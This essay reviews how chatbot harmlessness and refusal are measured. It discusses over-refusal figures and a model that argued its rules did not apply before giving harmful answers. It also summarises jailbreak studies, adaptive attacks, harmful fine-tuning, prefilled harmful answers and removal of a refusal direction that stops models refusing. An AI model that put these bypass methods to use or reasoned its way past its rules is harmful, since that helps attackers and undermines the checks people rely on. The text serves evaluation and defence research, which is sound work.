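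To test this, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the terms and trained the models again. GPT-2's refusals of safe questions fell from 33.74% to 23.18% and OPT's from 25.95% to 21.41%, while Pythia's rose slightly. However, all three models refused fewer unsafe questions, as you might expect with less safety data. Removing the same number of conversations at random would have shown how much of the change was due to the identity terms. The uneven refusal rates between groups are better evidence of a learned association than this comparison is.

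A chatbot that refuses to help people who mention their own ethnicity harms them, but its harmless rate would probably rise. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the April 2022 work and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of safety. Its results suggest that some of that trade-off came from this particular dataset.

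The audit does not explain why Google's chatbot became more harmless with AI labels than with human ones. Google's AI labeller judged the same pairs of answers as the human labellers did, so it had to choose between two bad answers just as often.

### Eight judges and the same answers

By 2026, automatic judges were doing much of the work that crowdworkers had done in 2022. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the judging model to classify answers as harmful.

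The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge mattered. They used two known attacks on two of Meta's small chatbots, with 520 harmful requests from a standard list, and gave the same set of chatbot answers to each of eight judges. One researcher labelled all 1,040 answers from the weaker attack by hand, following written criteria.

| Judge | Success rate against Llama 2 | Success rate against Llama 3 | Agreement with the hand labels (kappa) |
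|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's hand labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1-to-5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0-to-10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 |
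| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2. According to the hand labels, there was little difference between them. (Only the OpenAI result stayed statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for making several comparisons.)

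The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which was not given the requests, flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the researcher considered harmless. At least 32 of those answers contained a standard refusal phrase, so they appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Anthropic's automatic harmfulness score of 2022 could also mistake refusals for harmful answers.

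High overall agreement can hide a judge's errors. The eight judges were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 answers, or 89%, almost always because the attack had plainly failed. A judge that always answered "no" would have matched the hand labels 95.4% of the time. OpenAI Moderation, with 35 missed successes and 45 false alarms, matched them only 92.3% of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Because raw agreement depends on how common harmful answers are, the 90.7% agreement between people and the AI judge in Google's later study is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were harmful.

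Some disagreements were about what harm means. In one case, a chatbot agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. A judge that checked only for refusals would presumably count this as a successful attack, but nobody could build a bomb from the recipe. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a chatbot did what the user asked and whether its answer could cause harm. Their own criteria combined the two. An answer about weapons or hacking met them if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work, while a fake news story had to be believable enough to do some damage.

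The hand labels are one person's opinion, as the researchers acknowledge, so the kappa column measures agreement with that person, not accuracy. Large differences appeared whichever judge was used, and all eight judges put the second attack's success rate at least 58 percentage points above the first's on both chatbots. A gap of two or three points, however, may reflect the choice of judge more than a difference between the chatbots.

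### When two rates can be compared

Even with better judges, two accurately measured rates can describe different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical analogy. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that does not show the new treatment is better, even if both counts are perfect.

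They set two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities should be worth comparing. A researcher has to specify what counts as success, what range of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker may do. The second is that each measured rate should be a valid estimate of the quantity it stands for. A precise definition, such as "the answer contains the word 'hibiscus'", can still be useless as a definition of harm.

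The number of attempts is one detail that can make two rates incomparable. Suppose that chatbot A always gives a harmful answer to 10 out of 100 requests and never to the others, while chatbot B has a 10% chance of giving one to any of the 100. With one attempt per request, the expected success rate is 10% for both. If the attacker makes 20 independent attempts at each request and counts the best one, the rate for A is still 10%, but for B it is

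$$1-(1-0.1)^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Chouldechova and colleagues found a version of this in an experiment with 100 malicious requests. As they made a chatbot's answers more random, the average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest settings. But the chance of success varied much more from request to request, which affects how often repeated attempts succeed.

They also observe that most studies of this kind treat safety as refusal, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

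### The early papers by these standards

None of the early studies that compared human and AI feedback would fully satisfy these later critics, although some come closer than others.

| Study | What raters decided | Did the researchers report agreement? | Did they count refusals separately from harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2022 | Which answer was more harmful, largely by their own lights | Yes, between workers and researchers | No |
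| Anthropic's red-teaming study, August 2022 | How successful an attack was, from 0 to 4 | Yes, among several raters | No |
| *Constitutional AI*, December 2022 | Which answer was more harmless or, in a tie, less evasive | Not for the crowdworkers | No, the score combined them |
| Google, 2023 | Whether each answer was harmless | For rankings, but not for these verdicts | No |

The two Anthropic studies from earlier in 2022 look better in this respect than their successors because their researchers published unflattering figures on how often people disagreed. *Constitutional AI* had much more explicit principles for its AI judge, but its human judges still had no definition of harm.

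The comparison between RL-CAI and HH RLHF meets the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions reasonably well, because the same pool of workers judged both chatbots under the same instructions. It has trouble meeting the second, because the score also rewarded being less evasive. Google also asked its raters the same question about both chatbots, and the 12-point gap it found is larger than the differences between judges in the weaker attack that Wan and colleagues studied. Google's harmless rate validly measures only how often raters saw harm.

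Stricter methods were available at the time. In September 2022, DeepMind gave its raters written rules. In 2023, Dai and colleagues listed 14 categories of harm and told workers to call an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Workers then ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness, so a refusal to explain how to become a serial killer could rank above another answer for harmlessness but below it for helpfulness.

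### What laboratories report in 2026

AI companies now publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with most major releases. These reports give separate scores for harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 has one section for "violative" requests, which break its usage policy, and another for benign ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate on violative requests and an over-refusal rate on benign ones. It tests longer conversations separately.

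An online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, gives some of the figures:

| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Mythos Preview refused far fewer harmless requests than the older model but gave about three times as many harmful answers. A single score would have shown only which model did better overall. Almost all of the increase in harmful answers came from illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had newly added, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. Without that category, the two models would have looked about equally harmless.

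Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard *OR-Bench* requests, which Cui and colleagues had picked because models refused them. Claude's later over-refusal rate of 0.06% comes from a test with different requests, so the two rates don't show that Claude has improved more than a thousandfold.

A model can still improve on one score while getting worse on the other. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the opposite pattern, in which the model rarely over-refused but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on "Safeguards and Harmlessness".

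OpenAI makes the same separation in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, reporting that the model improved on its predecessor both in responding safely to unsafe requests and in avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. Its phrase "safely completing" unsafe requests allows for the middle ground between refusal and harmful help that Cui and colleagues had in mind.

OpenAI also made its tests harder, because models had begun to score close to the maximum on the older ones. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a set of difficult conversations based on real use and built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. It warns that error rates on this set do not represent those in ordinary traffic. The main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids, so "I can't answer that" would pass, as it would have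 in 2022.

Besides the model's own refusals, users of Claude Fable 5.1 encounter separate classifiers that Anthropic runs to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic says these will also block some harmless requests, but reports fewer such mistakes than when it launched Fable 5. Instructions also affect how a model responds, as they did for Llama 2. Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than when developers used the model without a system prompt.

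Evaluators still mostly describe the quality of a refusal rather than measure it. For example, Anthropic says that Opus 5's answers in some conversations about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

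## 2023 to 2026: whether harmlessness scores predict resistance to attack

Repeated attempts can separate two chatbots that look equally safe on a single try, and Google's harmless rate of 88% for AI feedback could hide such a difference. If chatbot A has a 12% chance of failing on any prompt, ten tries at each will draw at least one harmful answer for

$$1-0.88^{10} \approx 72\%$$

of the prompts. If chatbot B always fails on the same 12% of prompts, the figure stays at 12%.

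Chatbot B isn't safe either, because an attacker whose first wording fails can try another. If each new wording has an independent 12% chance of being one that B always fails on, an attacker who tries ten will also succeed at least once 72% of the time. An attacker who learns from the refusals should succeed more often, but we can't tell from the harmless rate how much more often.

Real chatbots presumably fall between A and B. Anthropic's researchers could have estimated where RL-CAI fell, since they had 256 answers to each of 64 prompts, but they published the average predicted harm rather than the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer.

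Simply repeating a request can greatly raise an attack's measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to a small version of Llama 2 set to give very varied answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success, compared with the 31% that the earlier study reported for a single try. The two studies used different judges, but most of the rise probably comes from the repetition. Neither figure is a good measure of danger, because many of the 160 requests were not really harmful.

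### What a robustness test needs

To measure adversarial robustness, researchers have to state who the attacker is and what that person can do. Someone who can only read a chatbot's replies is in a much weaker position than someone who has its weights. Researchers also have to limit the number of attempts and let the attacker choose each input based on earlier replies. The result should reflect the attacker's best attempt, for example by reporting the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked.

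A weak defence can look nearly perfect if it isn't tested against an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. These two defences protect against malicious instructions hidden in a document, not against a malicious user. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power, so the rates show that the defences can fail, not how much effort an ordinary person would need to break them.

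The comparisons of AI and human feedback look like this by the same requirements:

| Test | Attacker | Attempts | Inputs chosen in response to the chatbot? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI*, Elo | Crowdworkers, mostly trying to provoke harm | No set number per request | Yes | Preferences over all conversations |
| *Constitutional AI*, harmfulness score | None, 64 fixed prompts | 256 answers per prompt | No | Average predicted harm |
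| Google, harmless rate | None, prompts from older conversations | One answer per prompt | No | Share of answers judged harmless |

None of them has a worst-case measure. (The 2022 red-teaming study came closer, by keeping the worst answer in each conversation, but it then averaged those too.)

The early tests were still harder than a list of blunt questions. People who were trying to cause harm had written the prompts, including the ones Google reused, and the conversations in Anthropic's Elo tests were live, so a worker who met a refusal could argue with it. The format limited how far a worker could push, because each conversation presumably continued from the answer the worker picked, which in December 2022 was the less harmful one. When one chatbot gave a harmful answer, the conversation would usually have continued from the other chatbot's reply.

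### Early Claude models under attack

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published an attack on RL-CAI. The closest substitutes are the commercial Claude models, which Anthropic trained partly with AI feedback.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested Claude v1.3 and GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data and half from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. They sent each request first on its own and then with each of 28 attacks, and labelled the answers by hand. They had only the access that an ordinary chat user has.

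| Share of requests that drew a harmful answer | Claude v1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent plainly | 0% | 3% |
| Average of the 28 attacks | 17% | 32% |
| Most effective single attack | 84% | 94% |
| At least one of the 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

(The averages are worked out from the rates published for each attack.)

Claude therefore had a perfect harmless rate on the plain requests, but this did not predict its result in the last row. Claude looked almost twice as resistant as GPT-4 to the average attack. Twelve of the 28 attacks never worked on it, including several of a popular kind that Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse, but an attacker could still choose from the other 16.

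The attacks also worked on 317 new requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks. Both models had refused all of these requests when asked plainly. At least one of three attacks got a harmful answer from Claude for 99% of the requests and from GPT-4 for 96%. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so the rates measure how often the models complied more than how often they gave usable help.

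A year later, published attack success rates for Claude 2 ranged from near zero to 100%. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, ran a standard collection of attacks on 33 models, using 510 harmful tasks. No attack they tried on Claude 2 worked more than 4.8% of the time, while the best attack on the summer 2023 version of GPT-4 worked 54.8% of the time. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports 100% success against Claude 2.0 and the Claude 3 and 3.5 models.

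The two studies used different requests and judges, and the attack paper's judges misread some safe replies from Claude 2.1 as harmful. I doubt that these differences and errors explain much of the gap between 5% and 100%. Some of the *HarmBench* attacks adjusted to a model's replies, but the researchers ran the same collection on every model, whereas the later attack was fitted to Claude. The 4.8% result showed only that Claude 2 was very hard to break with attacks that nobody had designed for it.

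### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Companies now often surround a chatbot with classifiers, separate models that screen what goes in and what comes out. That makes it harder to learn anything about training from an attack on a finished product. One Anthropic study did take the layers apart. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives these success rates on a random sample of prompts from its red-teaming:

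| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | About 16% |
| Model with harmlessness training | About 14% |
| The same, with a classifier on inputs | 2% |
| The same, with classifiers on inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

Harmlessness training removed about two points, and the classifiers removed nearly all the rest. The classifiers are filters and, despite their name, have little to do with how Anthropic trained RL-CAI. The 2022 Elo scores had shown a large difference in harmlessness between a helpful-only model and a harmless one on ordinary provocations, but here that difference shrank to almost nothing under attack.

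The figures probably understate the effect of training somewhat. The prompts came from people trying to get past a protected system, who had little reason to send the blunt requests that a trained model refuses most reliably. An attack also counted as a success only if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a helpful-only model, which may be why just 16% of attacks succeeded even against the untrained model.

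In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defined as ones that work on more than 75% of harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The random search alone found 63 for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each.

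That is a real difference between companies, but a result of zero does not rule out working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Their automatic judges also missed about 24% of the successes that people had identified in a check. Most importantly, they left out every attack that searches for a weakness by watching the model's replies, because running so many would have cost too much.

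Other researchers did run such attacks on the same Claude models later in the year. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an uncensored open model to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four out of five AI judges from different companies agreed that it was.

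| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises for the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| A search that adapts to the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 more than a hundred times as often as the fixed disguises did, partly because each search used several prompts. This is consistent with FAR.AI finding no universal attack, since a method that works on 5% of requests is far from universal. Franco's requests also covered ten kinds of harm, including misinformation and insults, which companies guard against less closely than weapons.

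Fable 5.1 did worse than the older Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference, but it probably doesn't explain why the figure in one row rose eighteenfold while the figure in the other rose less than twofold.

The models also differed in how often they replied, which matters because an empty reply can't be harmful. Over the last two kinds of attack, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among attempts that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 therefore disappears for the adaptive search, though not for the single rewording. This comparison no longer covers the same requests for each model, and we don't know what the missing replies would have contained. Anthropic's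 classifiers may have blocked some of them, which would fit the very low rates for hacking requests on both Fable models.

As Franco points out, frequent refusals improve a model's score on a test like this even if the model is just as easy to break once it answers, so making a model less evasive can lower its score. Anthropic's instructions to crowdworkers in December 2022 had the opposite effect, lowering the scores of evasive chatbots. HH RLHF lost to RL-CAI on harmlessness Elo but quite possibly would have beaten it under attack, simply because it gave an attacker fewer answers to exploit.

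### Did AI feedback make models easier or harder to break?

All these tests show that models trained partly with AI feedback can be broken, but not whether the same models would have been easier or harder to break if trained with human feedback instead. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Google's two harmlessness chatbots could have been used for the comparison if the same adaptive attacker had tried to break both on the same budget. Zhang's replication with Llama 3-8B didn't include a chatbot trained on human feedback, and its attack success rate came from a fixed list of prompts.

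*HarmBench* doesn't settle whether AI feedback or human labels make a model more resistant to attack, because the answer depends on which models are compared. It tested Claude 2, which Anthropic trained with AI feedback, and Llama 2, which Meta trained with human safety labels. Among the attacks that the researchers ran on both, the highest success rate was 4.8% against Claude 2 and 22.1% against the largest Llama 2. But GPT-4 did much worse than either, at 54.8%, and OpenAI had also used some AI feedback to train it, according to Wei and colleagues. The models also differ in size, data and the rest of their development.

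Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were no harder to attack within the six families of open models they examined, but that families differed widely. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, by contrast, had reported that larger RLHF models were harder to attack on one of its measures. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size, but who labelled the answers is only one part of a training method.

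Even a well-controlled comparison of two chatbots might not show much. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small models, three pretrained on each of 25 text collections, and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

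| What two models shared | Correlation between their failures, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 |
| Only the same pretraining text | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models trained on the same text in the same way, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, failed on noticeably different prompts. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against its counterpart from another pretraining run only 27% of the time.

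How *often* a model broke depended more on the text, which explained about 49% of the variation. The pretraining run explained 32%, and the order of the safety examples explained the other 19%. The models had a billion parameters, a fiftieth the size of Anthropic's in 2022, and larger ones may be steadier. But if shuffling the safety examples can change the rate, a gap of a few points between one AI-trained chatbot and one human-trained chatbot would be weak evidence about the labels. Researchers would need to train both chatbots from the same pretrained model, then repeat the comparison with several other pretrained models.

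The labels may matter less than the prompts. Wei and colleagues blame jailbreaks on safety training that covers a much narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, and on conflicts between the goals of safety training and following instructions. Neither cause has much to do with whether a person or a model chose the better answer. Bai and colleagues report that all the chatbots in the 2022 experiment went through reinforcement learning on the same prompts, so RL-CAI and HH RLHF probably had many of the same gaps in their safety training.

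Cheaper labels could still improve resistance to attack. A developer who can use AI to label a million new attacks overnight can train on a wider range of them than one who has to pay people to read them, and that was part of Anthropic's hope for the method. But the advantage would come from having more data, which a developer using human feedback could also get with enough money.

### Training on traits instead of harms

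If gaps in the training prompts are the problem, teaching a model something more general might protect it against attacks it has never seen. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for this in *Latent Personality Alignment*. They trained models on 66 statements about personality and no examples of harm. The models had to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and disagree with ones expressing malice or flattery.

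The researchers used latent adversarial training. For each statement, a program looks for a small change to the model's internal activity that would make the model answer wrongly, and training then teaches the model to answer correctly despite the change. On Llama 3 8B, plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack succeeded 12% to 27% of the time before training and 0% to 6% afterward. The average failure rate on other collections of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with the bad traits, one adaptive attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% before any training. The content of the statements therefore seems to matter as well as the procedure.

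The effect was much smaller on Llama 2 7B, where the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 40% to 34% and that of plain requests stayed at 3%. A version tuned harder for safety cut the attack's success rate to 16% but did worse on harmless prompts. The trained Llama 3 model refused 97.3% of the hard *OR-Bench* requests, which are safe but sound dangerous. Le and colleagues compare this favourably with 99.6% for a rival method, but it is still close to refusing everything that sounds dangerous, which is an easy way to resist attacks. They don't report the figure for Llama 3 before their training, so we can't tell how much of the over-refusal came from that training.

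The models tested in 2026 also did not face an attacker who had studied their defence. Mazeika and colleagues tried a more direct form of adversarial training, in which they trained a small model against a constantly updated supply of one type of attack. That attack then succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% on a similar model without the training. An adaptive attack of a different type succeeded 60.8% of the time on the trained model and 66.5% on the other, so resistance to the first attack had hardly carried over. Training on traits may well carry over better, but the 2026 results don't show whether it does, because they come from standard attacks, the kind that made Claude 2 look almost unbreakable.

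The trait experiment is rather indirect evidence about Constitutional AI. Both methods rely on broad statements of good character, but Bai and colleagues applied theirs to 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harm, so RL-CAI had seen many harmful requests. They also did not alter the model's internal activity to make it more resistant to attack. Le and colleagues used no AI feedback and started with models that Meta had already trained for safety.

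In 2023, Anthropic trained a chatbot using AI labels based on a single principle. The labels concerned traits such as the desire for power, yet crowdworkers judged the chatbot nearly as harmless as RL-CAI, so what it learned had carried over to ordinary provocations without adversarial training. Its harmlessness results don't include an attack success rate.

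## 2023 to 2026: how deeply refusals are embedded

Attackers who can only send messages to a chatbot cannot change the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open model can also write the beginning of its answers, train it further or edit its internal workings, and some companies let customers fine-tune models without seeing the weights. Researchers studying whether refusals survive such changes often speak of "depth", but they use the word for three different properties.

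| Sense of depth | What researchers change | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence through the answer | The opening words of the answer | Whether the model still turns back to a refusal, and how far training changed its choice of each later word |
| Persistence through training | The weights, by further fine-tuning | The rate of harmful answers before and after |
| Spread inside the model | The model's internal activity | How many refusals disappear when one component is missing |

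Harmlessness ratings don't measure any of these, because raters saw only finished answers from unaltered chatbots. If a chatbot would help with a burglary whenever its answer began with "Sure", but in practice its answer always begins with "I can't", raters will see only the refusal.

### After a little more training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further fine-tuned two chatbots whose developers had put great effort into safety training, including RLHF. Some of the new data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers then sent the chatbots 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, counting only the 5s as harmful.

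| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |

Before the extra training, Llama gave a harmful answer to one or two of the 330 requests, a harmless rate above 99%. After one pass through a harmless dataset, it gave about 40 or 50 harmful answers. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made "relatively surface-level changes" to the models. They also mention a more general explanation, that neural networks tend to forget whatever new training doesn't exercise. To show that refusals are unusually shallow, one would have to compare how much they weakened with how much some other habit the chatbots had learned at the same stage did.

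Preference training does not protect refusals from later fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 that had a 0% attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests after direct preference optimisation. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the rate to 67%, and using 5,000 examples raised it only to 68%.

In the experiment most similar to Constitutional AI, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a constitution of five rules, one of them against helping with serious harm. They used model-written documents, then example answers, then reinforcement learning in which a Claude model judged whether each answer followed the constitution. Next they rewarded the model for breaking the rule against harm, but only when a harmful request came in a particular disguise.

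Halfway through that training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b. By the end, the difference had almost disappeared. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the final rate to 65%. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the delay did not come from that rule. This is a much harsher test than Alpaca, since the new reward opposed the old one. The constitution still affected how the models reasoned. They argued that their rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

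### After the first few words

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one in the light of those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far safety training had changed the choice at each position. They took a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, and at every position k compared the safety-trained ("aligned") model's probabilities for the next token with those of the pretrained ("base") model:

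$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\bigr)=\sum_{w}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and w runs over every possible next token. The result, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models agree exactly. To simplify, suppose the next token either starts a refusal or doesn't. If the aligned model gives refusal a probability of 98% and the base model 10%, the divergence is 2.16. If the probabilities are 12% and 10% ten tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence is 0.002.

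The real curves had roughly that shape. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, an open Google model, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer instead, the model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40.

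Starting a pretrained model's answer with a refusal made it much less likely to be harmful. Llama 2 with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer began "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had taught it how a refusal usually continues. Safety training could therefore prevent nearly all of these harmful answers just by changing the first few words.

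Reinforcement learning does little to correct this, because it rewards only answers the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. This should apply to RL-CAI as much as to HH RLHF, because it doesn't depend on whether humans or an AI supplied the preferences. Anthropic's April 2022 data may be a partial exception. Those conversations continued from the more harmful answer, so some comparisons concerned what to say after a harmful answer. But starting a new reply is presumably easier than stopping in the middle of one.

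Two papers offer mathematical explanations for why training affects early tokens more than later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals regardless of the training method, partly because they influence every token after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which the model's predictions for later tokens stay close to the base model's after each training step.

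Whether a refusal persists through an answer and whether it survives further training are probably connected. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's token probabilities changed most at the first few tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. The final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

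Newer training methods can extend the changes made by safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged preference-training method. Averaged across models, it lowered the log probability of tokens 20 to 100 in unsafe answers by 9.0 per token, compared with 3.3 for the baseline method. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 8,000 times less likely than before safety training, compared with 27 times for the baseline. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for models that reason in writing, likewise shows divergence that stays high through the answer on safety prompts and low on general ones.

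In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment of the conversation before deciding whether to help. Its safety training mainly changed this assessment. The divergence peaked near the decision and then faded, so the critical point had moved to a later, less obvious place.

### Inside the model

A model passes information between layers as long lists of numbers. A consistent pattern across those numbers, called a direction, often corresponds to one idea. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one such direction. Removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests.

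*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that no single direction controls refusal in gpt-oss-20b. Removing the best candidate reversed only 4% of refusals while leaving the model coherent.

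By this measure, gpt-oss-20b refuses about as deeply as any model could. Yet Khursheed and colleagues raised its rate of harmful answers to disguised requests from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of reinforcement learning. Refusals can evidently be widespread inside a model and still weaken quickly under training, at least for one kind of request.

A model can still have a deep grasp of harm when its refusals are fragile. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer grew longer, signs that the model recognised the harm became easier to detect in its internal activity. The model recognised the harm but failed to stop writing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that some refusal behaviour is localised in some models, but warns that this does not make safety as a whole "merely an appended filter".

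### The square-root relation of April 2022

One early result bears indirectly on how deeply refusals are embedded. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues tracked each chatbot's preference-model score and its KL divergence from the starting model during reinforcement learning. For much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

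Their explanation treats training as a small change, of size δ, to the starting model's probabilities. Nobody had trained the starting model to score well, so there is no reason for it to sit at a peak, and a small step in the right direction should raise the score in proportion to δ. The divergence behaves differently. It is zero at the start and can never be negative, so it begins at its minimum and grows with the square of δ:

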